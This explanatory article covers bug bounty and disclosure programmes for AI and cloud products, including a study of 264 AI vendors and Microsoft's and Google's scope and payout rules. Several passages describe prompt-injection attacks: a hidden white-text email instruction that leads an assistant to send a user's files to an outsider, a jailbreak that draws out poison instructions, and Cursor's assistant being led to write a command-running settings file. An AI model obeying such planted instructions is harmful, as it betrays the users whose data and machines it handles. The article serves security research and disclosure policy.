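# Bug bounties for cloud and AI systems: what is in scope, and why AI safety issues are often excluded

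## What is a bug bounty, and what does its scope decide?

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws in its products. The outsiders are called researchers, hackers or bug hunters, and the company is called the vendor. Researchers usually earn nothing unless the vendor accepts a report. Some vendors run their own programmes, and others hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to take in reports and handle payments. Whether a vendor accepts a report depends on the programme's scope, which is the set of products, kinds of flaw and testing methods that the rules allow.

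Companies built these programmes for ordinary software and began extending them to AI in earnest in 2023. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) traced AI vendors' policies through web archives and found only scattered changes before then, the earliest in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded an AI product. On April 11, 2023, OpenAI opened a programme with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). In October, Microsoft announced an AI bounty of up to $15,000, starting with the AI features of its Bing search engine. On October 26, Google widened its existing reward programme to cover attacks on generative AI (Richardson and Hansen, 2023, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*).

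### How a report travels

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the life of a vulnerability report into discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In the discovery phase, somebody probes a product, by hand or with automated tools, until it does something it should not. The usual rule is that researchers may imitate real attackers, but only as far as they must to confirm that the flaw exists. This rule appears in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and with Japanese, Dutch and British bodies.

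The researcher then submits a written report of the flaw, often through a web portal. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, a good report names the product and version, lists the steps that reproduce the problem on a fresh installation, includes a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack) and explains what an attacker could gain. The vendor's staff need these details for triage, which means checking, reproducing, rating and routing each report.

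Microsoft first checks whether a report concerns a security vulnerability, which typically takes up to two business days. Reports that pass get a case number and a case manager. Staff then try to reproduce the attack and rate its severity, which can take another two weeks. Microsoft sends cases rated critical or important to the product's engineers. It closes cases rated low or moderate, along with reports of behaviour it considers intended, though it may revisit them in later releases. The portal marks a closed case "Complete" whether or not anybody has fixed the flaw, so the attack may still work after a researcher's valid report has received that status.

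Developing the fix typically takes longest, but Microsoft may pay the reporter before the fix is released. Once the assessors have settled the severity, a bounty team decides whether the report qualifies for money. If several people report the same flaw, the first eligible report receives the bounty. A later reporter may be paid something only if they give Microsoft information it did not already have.

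Finally, the vendor releases the fix and publishes an advisory describing the flaw, often under a CVE number from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Customers then have to install the update, unless the product is a cloud service, which the vendor updates itself.

Vendors differ over what researchers may publish and when. Microsoft lets researchers describe a flaw in general terms once it is fixed, but they must withhold detailed attack code for another 30 days. Google also requires researchers to give it time for a fix if they want to be paid, but says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence". OpenAI at first forbade researchers to publish anything they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, called that rule "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with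 Bugcrowd*. CISA advises vendors against such blanket bans. It also doubts that long embargoes are useful, since attackers may find the same flaw on their own.

### Bounties, disclosure programmes and coordinated disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which people often confuse with bug bounties, is a practice in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines it more broadly to include everyone who needs to know, from the finder to the public, and the centre has coordinated disclosures this way since 1988. CVD requires no money and no programme, so a researcher can follow it with a vendor that has published nothing about disclosure, or go through an intermediary such as CERT/CC.

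A vulnerability disclosure programme provides a published channel and rules for reporting flaws, without payment. A bug bounty also pays for reports. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a disclosure programme for its own websites through HackerOne, a platform best known for bounties, but offers no monetary reward. CISA treats a published policy as the first step for any vendor and a bounty as an incentive to consider later. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and a standing order to US civilian federal agencies both require a disclosure policy but let organisations decide whether to pay.

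Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors. About 40% ran a bounty, some by invitation only, and 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards. About 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no public reporting channel.

### What goes into a scope

Most scopes begin by listing the assets that researchers may test, such as websites, apps, models or programming interfaces. Microsoft's first AI scope, for example, covered Bing's chat features in the browser and in two mobile apps. Scopes then list the kinds of flaw that qualify and the exclusions. Google (2023) wrote this part of its first AI scope as a table of attack scenarios, each marked as in or out of scope. Google excluded issues it already knew about. It also excluded findings in which a product returned text that appeared to be under copyright, because it had a different channel for those.

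A bounty's scope also limits how researchers may test. CISA's suggested prohibitions include planting malware, copying or deleting data, guessing passwords by brute force, flooding a service until it fails, and tricking staff into giving access. Within those limits, the agency wants scopes to be as wide as possible, arguing that a real attacker will ignore any boundary the vendor sets. Many vendors do not state which systems are in scope. Piao and colleagues found such a statement in 88% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 49% of those that did not.

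A vendor uses the scope to decide which reports earn a bounty and how much priority to give them. At Microsoft, a researcher who reports a flaw in a product outside the programme gets no bounty, even if the company adds that product later. Triage staff also have less reason to spend days on a report that the rules exclude. But a vendor may still accept such a report, because the flaw can be worth fixing. Microsoft may then thank the researcher in public and pay nothing.

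Third, scope affects a researcher's legal risk. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to ban researchers who follow the rules or take legal action against them. Researchers whose testing goes beyond the rules may lose that protection, and unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime under statutes such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Security impact and the vocabulary of AI attacks

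Conventional bounties pay for security impact, meaning a demonstrated breach of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that only authorised people can alter it or change what a system does, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. Confidentiality is especially hard to protect in cloud services because many customers share the same machines. Each customer has a separate space, called a tenant, and a cross-tenant flaw lets one customer access another's. A single such flaw can expose many organisations at once.

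A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any document that the system fetches all reach the model together. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many attacks to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which lets anyone who can get text to the model try to give it instructions. Such an attack is called prompt injection. It is direct if the attacker is the user and types the instructions, and indirect if the attacker plants them in an email, web page or file that the system will read while working for somebody else.

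A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block, for instance by framing the request as role play. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. In model extraction, an attacker sends queries and uses the answers to work out the model's internal parameters or to build a copy that behaves the same way. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it can occur without an attacker. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* group jailbreaks and hallucinations together as material that a user generates "in your own session". Microsoft uses "content-related issues" for reports about what a model says, as opposed to reports about access to data or systems. A safety bounty is a programme that pays for reports of failures in a model's safeguards, or of harmful behaviour without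 a conventional breach.

These terms overlap because some name a technique and others a result. NIST sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants. Three of its categories follow the classic security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with privacy in place of confidentiality. The fourth, misuse enablement, covers attempts to get around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, such as jailbreaks. The same technique can fall into different categories, since an injected instruction may leak a stranger's files or only make the model swear. Microsoft deals with this by including the consequence in its definition of prompt injection, which requires unintended output with "a specific security impact".

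Terms for the underlying problem also vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common reporting form for AI systems and defines its terms. The broadest is "flaw", a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call a set of conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals call it a "vulnerability", usually when discussing threats to software. Safety and security departments can therefore use different names for the same defect, and the security department usually runs the bounty.

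### Four reports about one assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions using a customer's emails and files, and four researchers write to the company about it.

The first sets up two test tenants, A and B, and finds that an altered request from A returns a document belonging to B. This is a cross-tenant flaw and a breach of confidentiality. The language model may have nothing to do with it. A likely cause is a missing permission check in the code that fetches documents, a kind of bug that cloud services had long before they had assistants. Triage staff can reproduce the result by sending the same request, and engineers can add the check.

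The second researcher sends a test account an email containing an instruction in white text on a white background. When the account's owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant follows the instruction, gathers files from the owner's folders and sends them to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection. It breaches confidentiality and arguably integrity as well, since the attacker now controls what the assistant does. The attacker and victim are different people, and the victim only asked for a summary. The model is part of the cause because it treated a stranger's text as an instruction, which no one-line change can fix. It is quicker to stop the files from getting out, perhaps by preventing the assistant from sending them to unknown addresses.

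The third report comes from someone who, in a private chat, coaxed the assistant into giving instructions for making a poison. This is a jailbreak, which NIST's scheme classes as misuse enablement. The researcher did not see anyone else's data, take over an account or interrupt the service. Any harm will probably fall on people outside the system, and only if the instructions work and a reader acts on them. The report describes a flaw, since the output violates the vendor's policy, and a safety engineer would call it a hazard. To judge how serious it is, the vendor needs to know whether the recipe is correct and whether it was already available in a library, but a team that normally checks for stolen data may have no one who can tell.

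The fourth researcher asked when a supplier's contract would expire, and the assistant hallucinated a date that appears in none of the files. There was no attacker and no safeguard to defeat, and asking again may produce the right answer. The wrong date resembles an integrity problem, but NIST uses "integrity violation" only when an attacker makes the system misperform. Under the *FLARE-AI* definitions, the wrong date is a flaw if the vendor has a policy, even an unwritten one, that answers should match the files. It would also be an incident if a customer had relied on it, missed the renewal and lost money. Most people would consider the leak between tenants A and B a more serious defect, but it has not yet harmed anyone, so it is not an incident.

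## What do AI companies' programmes accept and refuse?

Those four researchers could not tell from most AI companies' published rules whether to expect a reward. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh studied 264 vendors. More than a third have no reporting channel, and only 48 (18%) mention AI flaws or AI products. The companies that mention AI almost always accept reports of unauthorised access to data. Those that mention jailbreaks or hallucinations usually refuse reports of them.

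### How the researchers chose and read the policies

The sample came from the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for software buyers. It covers nine AI categories, including chatbot platforms, code assistants, model providers and data science platforms, and counts each company once. A firm that sells both a model and a coding assistant counts as a model provider. The sample leaves out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website. A preliminary look suggested that smaller vendors using off-the-shelf AI do not yet address AI in their policies, so the 18% figure is probably too high for the wider economy.

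The team looked for policies in security.txt files, where websites state how to report flaws, and on the platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr. They also searched the web and checked each company's own site. They found 168 documents. They may have missed a few reporting addresses, but a researcher trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

They then divided each document into up to 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and legal terms. For the 48 policies that mention AI, they split the relevant text into 422 short passages and labelled each by theme. Two authors separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82). One author labelled the rest.

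Coverage depends heavily on what a company sells. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms, which outsiders may find harder to reach and attack. In their policies, 48% of model providers addressed AI, against 17% of other vendors. This gap matters because many apps run on another company's model. A researcher who finds a flaw in such an app may not know whose model it uses, and the app's vendor may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues want app vendors either to forward such reports or to name their suppliers and link to the suppliers' policies.

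### Which AI flaws are in scope

The 48 policies contain 140 statements about whether a type of AI flaw is in scope. Of these, 94 put the flaw in scope and 46 exclude it. The table gives the counts for eight of the 18 types that Piao and colleagues distinguished.

| Type of AI flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
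| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives two of these rates as 45% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but the main text gives 42% and 14%. Calculating the rates from the counts gives 45% for harmful output and 14% for hallucination.

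Each percentage covers only the few policies that mention that type. The 27% for jailbreaking means that three vendors out of 264 expressly accept jailbreaks and eight expressly refuse them, while the rest state no position. With numbers this small, one more company could change a rate considerably. For example, a second vendor accepting hallucinations would raise that rate from 14% to 25%. Model providers account for about 60% of the statements, so the table mostly reflects how they write their rules. Some programmes do not pay, so a flaw can be in scope without earning its finder a reward.

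The figure for harmful output is the hardest to interpret because the category also includes insecure output. Insecure output handling is an ordinary security problem in which a program passes a model's text to a browser or database without checking it, so an attacker may be able to insert commands. Glean, a workplace search company, lists "insecure output handling" as in scope, right after data exfiltration. Priceline, the travel company, refers instead to "harmful, inappropriate, or misleading responses". If some of the ten acceptances resemble Glean's, fewer than ten policies accept harmful content itself.

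Wording also seems to matter. When policies describe a flaw by the security goal it breaks, such as control over who can read data, they accept it in 29 of 32 cases (91%). They accept 40 of 58 (69%) when they name an attack on a model, and 25 of 50 (50%) when they describe a problem with what generative AI produces. The same event can fit more than one description. The attack that hid an instruction in a white-text email was both a prompt injection, which four policies exclude, and unauthorised access to files, which none exclude. A researcher reporting it would be wise to lead with the stolen files. This also fits the reason vendors often give for exclusions, that a finding has no demonstrable security impact.

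### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles: 46 proactive (17%), 115 silent (44%) and 103 restrictive (39%).

The proactive vendors tell researchers what to do with AI reports, but they do not necessarily accept most of them. Google, for example, refuses jailbreaks. It is still one of nine "active supporters" that define the flaws they want and help people test for them. The others are Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Atlassian, Priceline and Skyscanner. Skyscanner, a travel search site, supplies an example query for testing its AI for bias. Priceline reviews AI reports case by case and pays for issues that can "be exploited in a meaningful way".

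Another 29 proactive vendors, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to their existing rules, usually with little explanation. The remaining eight do not treat AI issues as security flaws. They direct researchers to a separate form or email address and pay nothing for these reports. Dropbox and GitHub were in this group, as was OpenAI when the study's data ended in August 2025.

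The 115 silent vendors have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies to address AI. Of these, 49 have their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI attacks to the categories that researchers choose from when they submit a report. A researcher can therefore label a report as a prompt injection without knowing whether the vendor accepts such reports. The other 66 vendors do not offer these categories. Longpre and colleagues cite the study's findings on missing and narrow channels as a reason for a standard disclosure framework that all AI providers could use.

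"Restrictive" is a misleading name for the third profile, because 96 of its 103 companies have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. The other seven, under 3% of the sample, explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor calls attacks on its AI systems "ineligible", and Skroutz, a shopping site, excludes its AI chatbot. Nubank, a digital bank, says that reports about applications based on language models are "temporarily out of scope". The study's counts are slightly inconsistent, since 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse make 53 companies with a position on AI, but only 48 have policies that mention it.

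### Prices and policy changes

Once a vendor accepts an AI flaw, it usually pays as much as it would for a conventional one. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used one price list for all flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because the company regarded its AI products as core assets, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional ones. Most researchers' earnings therefore depend more on whether a flaw is in scope than on the price list.

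The team found in archived versions of the policies that 46 vendors made 205 AI-related changes between December 2018 and August 2025. Of these changes, 38% were additions to the scope or to the list of eligible flaws, and 19% were exclusions.

After Tripadvisor's exclusion in 2018, the next change listed in the study is from 2020, when Asana, which makes project management software, began accepting prompt injection reports. That date is doubtful because the paper gives the month as March in one place and June in another, and prompt injection became a common topic only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Three vendors made changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Companies tended to decide which products researchers could test before they set reward amounts or defined types of flaw. Microsoft made the most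 changes, mainly to its rewards.

### How policies compare with research and reported incidents

To see whether policies cover what academics study, Piao and colleagues collected 359 papers on AI security and safety from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. They removed papers about defensive uses of AI or about usability, which left 260. More than half of these dealt with attacks on models, such as model extraction, data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them). Vendors' policies have a similar technical emphasis but came later. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor expressly put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The real delay may be shorter, since a company could have accepted an AI flaw under its general rules. The choice of conferences also favours technical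 attacks, because papers about discrimination or psychological harm often appear elsewhere.

The team took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for 15%, but only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cover at length in their policies, made up less than 10% of incidents. OpenAI was the company named most often in the misinformation incidents, with 26% of the mentions, and its bounty rules placed such issues "strictly out of scope".

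The 41% and 5% figures describe different sets of companies. The incidents involve 47 vendors prominent enough to get into the database, whereas the 5% is a share of all 264 companies, or about 13. More than a third of the 264 have no channel for receiving reports. Among the 168 that have one, about 8% accept content issues, so the mismatch remains even when companies without a channel are excluded.

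A bigger problem is that the AI Incident Database does not measure harm. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that US airlines must report accidents but nobody has to report AI failures, so the database contains incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database.

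The count of entries can also differ greatly from the number of people affected. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for entries about chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 for 2025 and estimated that these represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Some entries concerned one person, while another drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A rise in entries may mean that systems have become more harmful, that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested.

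Some of these biases may exaggerate the mismatch, while others may understate it. Piao and colleagues suspect that the database over-represents misinformation, which is designed to attract attention, and under-represents security flaws, which vendors may fix quietly and attackers may exploit unnoticed. Both errors would make vendors' priorities look worse than they are. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that news-based databases also under-represent slow and diffuse harms, which could easily include everyday discrimination by an algorithm. The true share of content problems could therefore be above or below 41%.

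The incidents show that the public record contains many harms that most programmes do not invite people to report, but they cannot show that a bounty would have prevented them. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study them. They do not argue that vendors should put these harms in scope for bounties.

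### Written policy and actual practice

A company may fix flaws that its policy never mentions. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, an AI code editor, which they classed as silent even though it had already published an advisory about a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. SecurityWeek described a similar flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, which the security company Aim Labs discovered and which has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Cursor's assistant could create certain settings files without asking the user. An attacker could hide instructions in material that the assistant read and get it to write a settings file that ran commands on the user's computer.

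A vendor may also fix a flaw that its bounty excludes. Cursor had a bounty by 2026, when the security firm Mindgard complained that the company had left a flaw unpatched for seven months, according to The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. If a Windows user opened a project folder containing a malicious program named git.exe, Cursor would run it. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said that this was out of scope because its bounty generally excludes attacks that depend on malicious material already in the customer's workspace. It admitted that it had not replied to the researcher in good time. In August 2026 it changed the editor so that the planted program no longer runs.

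The git.exe flaw had little to do with AI, but the exclusion could also affect AI reports. Cursor makes customers responsible for the "repositories, prompts, external content" and tools they bring in, and indirect prompt injection usually arrives in this kind of material. Read literally, the rule could exclude attacks like the one Aim Labs found, although it is unclear from the wording how Cursor would apply it.

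Piao and colleagues could not examine private programmes, internal testing or what happens to reports after submission, so their figures are good evidence of what vendors tell researchers to expect but weaker evidence of what they fix or pay for.

### The leading AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The companies that build the most capable models have clearer positions than most of the 264 vendors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared seven of these companies in July 2025. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine, with evidence up to June 3.

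| Company | July 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks on harmful biology questions; security flaws also in scope |
| OpenAI | Early access for safety testers, no payment announced | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on five biology questions, April to June 2026 |
| Google | Several kinds of attack on AI, excluding jailbreaks | Up to $20,000 for AI security and abuse flaws |
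| Meta | Privacy and security issues only | Privacy and security issues only, $500 to $30,000 |
| xAI | None | Security flaws only, up to about $20,000; model behaviour excluded |
| DeepSeek | None | None found |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | None | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | None found |
| Mistral | Not covered | None found |

In the 2026 edition, only Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks. Both limit the offer to biological risks, select the participants and require them to sign confidentiality agreements.

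Some differences between the editions reflect changes in what the Future of Life Institute recorded. It listed no bounty for xAI in July 2025, but its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, described an xAI programme with payment figures from May. The July comparison also left out the security bounty that OpenAI had run since 2023, possibly because the institute was looking mainly for programmes that cover model behaviour.

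The 2026 edition's summary praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its detailed table lists only privacy and security issues as in scope for Meta. The edition also omits the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened on March 25, more than two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. That programme accepts some safety and abuse reports that do not involve a conventional security vulnerability, so OpenAI no longer fits the group that Piao and colleagues placed it in. Jailbreaks remain out of scope for the programme, though OpenAI occasionally runs separate private campaigns that accept them.

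## How do Microsoft and Google draw the line for cloud and AI products?

Microsoft and Google both pay researchers who show that an attacker could make an AI product act against another user, but not users who get the product to misbehave in a private chat. Many reports are less clear-cut, and what they earn depends on the product, the severity of the flaw and the quality of the evidence. Microsoft's rules for Copilot, its consumer assistant, show how one company decides these cases.

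### Which products the Copilot programme covers

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers Copilot in web browsers, Windows, the Edge browser, and its phone apps, as well as on WhatsApp and Telegram. Researchers must test with a personal account, and the flaw must work on the latest version.

The workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs inside Outlook, Teams, SharePoint and other programs where companies keep their mail and documents. Its own bounty programme ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and was open only to participants in the live event of Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking contest. At other times, a report about Microsoft 365 Copilot has to qualify under another programme or under Microsoft's general rules. Microsoft's staff pass each report to the right programme, so researchers need not worry much about which one applies.

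### How Microsoft rates severity

Microsoft staff next rate the flaw on a published scale called the AI bug bar. Microsoft divides AI vulnerabilities into two groups. Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, means changing a model's response to a request without changing the model. Inferential information disclosure means using a model's answers to work out something confidential, such as its training data, its weights (internal parameters) or what other people typed.

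Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do. The flaw is rated critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something first, the rating drops one step to important. Microsoft also lists a weaker result, in which the attacker only influences the output, but does not rate it. The same scale applies to adversarial examples.

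For inferential information disclosure, the rating depends mostly on how sensitive the information is:

| Attack | Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: copying a model's design or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Reconstructing individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Inferring a sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
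| Extracting another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Inferring whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Inferring a sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |

These attacks count only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", which Microsoft does not quantify. A researcher who recovers what looks like a training record therefore has to show that the model did not invent it.

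### What a complete report earns

On October 20, 2026, Microsoft replaced its high, medium and low grades for report quality with two, "Complete" and "Not Complete" (Microsoft, 2026). Besides the steps, proof of concept and impact that Microsoft already asked for, a complete report must give the conditions the attack needs and, as far as possible, the root cause of the flaw. Staff judge completeness on what the researcher first submits, although they may ask for more information later.

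The change matters because an incomplete report now earns a tenth of the full award. These are the amounts for complete reports about Copilot:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection; unsafe loading of untrusted data | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Faulty access control or authentication; database or command injection; tricking a server into sending requests | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
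| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation; inferential information disclosure; five conventional flaws such as cross-site scripting | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft's Copilot bounty program pays nothing for low-severity flaws. It has paid for moderate-severity ones only since February 2025, when *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) introduced awards of up to $5,000.

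Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* now pays much less for weak reports than it did in an earlier version from May 2026. A low-quality report of a critical code injection then earned $10,000, whereas an incomplete one now earns $3,000. The lowest award for critical inference manipulation fell from $2,000 to $800. Across the whole programme, the minimum fell from $250 to $100, while the maximum stayed at $30,000. Medium-quality reports, which used to earn well over half the maximum in many categories, no longer have their own grade and will now earn either the full amount or a tenth of it.

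Microsoft pays least for the two types of flaw specific to AI. A flaw that lets an attacker steal a confidential model is rated critical on the AI bug bar but earns at most $8,000, about a quarter of the top award for code injection. However, if a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest. A prompt injection that exposes a stranger's files might earn $12,000 as information disclosure, and one that makes Microsoft's servers run an attacker's code might earn $30,000. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to show that a prompt injection leads to a conventional security problem.

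### What the Copilot programme excludes

Microsoft will look at any report, but it lists types that typically earn no bounty. The most important exclusion for AI is prompt injection with no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This rules out most jailbreaks, since the person who types the prompt also receives the answer. A direct prompt injection could still qualify if it affected someone else, for example by making Copilot reveal another customer's conversation.

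Microsoft also excludes attempts to leak the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and does not consider such a leak a vulnerability. Google's March 2025 criteria accepted the leak if the prompt contained sensitive information. A leaked prompt is a security problem if it contains a password, for example, but probably not if it only tells the model to be polite. Microsoft still encourages researchers to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt and report the result, but it pays only if they find some further impact.

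Microsoft's third exclusion is for flaws in the OpenAI models that Copilot uses, which researchers should report to OpenAI. This makes sense when only OpenAI can retrain the model, but an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model or the software around it caused a failure. A jailbreak might also earn nothing from either company, because OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks too.

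Content-related issues are Microsoft's broadest exclusion. They include hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation, unfair treatment of demographic groups, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers can still report them through the Security Response Center's portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the security impact. Child sexual abuse material has to be reported elsewhere because the Security Response Center cannot accept it.

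Microsoft's staff decide whether each content report is in scope for investigation. They consider how detailed the response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the system. In the weapons category, for example, the response has to contain information that is not readily available to the public. Microsoft does not give these issues a severity rating, which determines the award and priority of a security case. A dangerous answer can therefore be in scope for investigation but out of scope for a bounty.

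People who report content issues may get public credit instead of a bounty. The Security Response Center's website has an "AI Safety Acknowledgements" list, separate from its lists for security researchers. But since July 2026, Microsoft has ranked its most valuable researchers by the money they receive rather than by points (*From points to payouts*, 2026). Somebody who reports only content issues earns no bounties and so cannot rise in that ranking, however useful the reports are.

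### How far the "broad mitigations" clause could reach

Microsoft also excludes "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". If engineers are already replacing a faulty component that causes a hundred similar bugs, the company gains little by paying for another. But outsiders usually cannot see which investigations are under way, and the Copilot rules contain no examples.

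Microsoft's rules for Azure, its cloud platform, name six exclusions that vary widely in scope. One is dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious package under the name of a company's internal one. Others cover vulnerabilities that depend on a particular tool, such as extensions for the VS Code editor. Two exclude entire products, Azure Defender for IoT and Azure Site Recovery. Microsoft added the six between August 2020 and April 2022, and all were still there in late 2026. The list also applies "without limitation", so the company can exclude patterns that it has not named.

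The clause probably lets Microsoft refuse reports of a specific technique that it is already working to block. Suppose several researchers find that Copilot will send data to an attacker by loading an image from a web address that contains the data. Microsoft could start work on blocking all such images and then refuse further reports of the same trick, even from someone who found a new place to hide the instruction. Read literally, the clause could cover all prompt injection, because Microsoft is surely looking for general defences against it. But Microsoft rates some prompt injections as critical and pays for reports of inference manipulation, which would be pointless if it excluded them all.

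This narrower use could still waste researchers' time. Prompt injections often share a cause, so a vendor can describe many different attacks as one pattern. A researcher could spend weeks on an attack without knowing that the company had started working on that pattern a month earlier. A dated public list for Copilot, like the one for Azure, would reduce this risk, though it might also show attackers where to look.

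### Cloud services and other customers' data

In cloud services, both companies pay most for flaws that need little or nothing from the victim. The March 2025 version of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* sets the highest awards for attacks in which the attacker has no relationship with the victim and the victim does nothing. Breaking into Google Cloud's production environment can earn $101,010. A breach between tenants that lets the attacker alter data earns $31,337 to $50,000 in the most important products, and one that only lets the attacker read data earns $25,000.

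If the attacker already has a role in the victim's organisation, the maximum falls to $20,000, because fewer people could carry out the attack and it endangers only that organisation. Anyone can open an account, so a flaw that works from any account puts every customer at risk.

Azure's bounty program has no separate award category for cross-tenant flaws. Microsoft pays up to $40,000 for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely or gain privileges, and up to $12,000 for flaws that disclose information. A 50% bonus for certain attacks on Key Vault, which stores customers' encryption keys, brings the maximum to $60,000. A researcher who can only read another tenant's files might therefore earn twice as much from Google, while one who can use the same flaw to take control may earn about as much from either company. Azure's program pays nothing for moderate flaws, but Copilot's does pay for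 them.

Researchers seeking these high awards face a difficulty, because the best proof of a cross-tenant flaw is another customer's data, which they may not access. Microsoft tells them to create their own test tenants and try to cross from one to another. They may also try to break out of the containers that separate customers' programs on shared machines, but they must stop once they succeed. They may not use other people's passwords, even leaked ones, or explore internal networks after getting in. Anyone who accidentally sees someone else's data must stop, delete it and tell Microsoft.

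Google sets similar limits and also excludes the applications that its cloud customers build. It judges impact by what a report demonstrates, not by what might be possible. But it also tells researchers to report a problem as soon as they find it, and promises that its panel will consider the maximum impact. A cautious researcher who reports early therefore has to trust the panel to work out the rest of the attack.

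### Microsoft's default scope since December 2025

Until late 2025, Microsoft might pay nothing for a serious flaw in a service that none of its bounty programmes listed. Tom Gallagher, head of engineering at the Security Response Center, changed this with a policy called "In Scope by Default". Any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services can now earn an award (*Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*, 2025). New services are in scope from the day they are released. Google, by contrast, usually pays nothing for flaws in a newly acquired company during the first six months.

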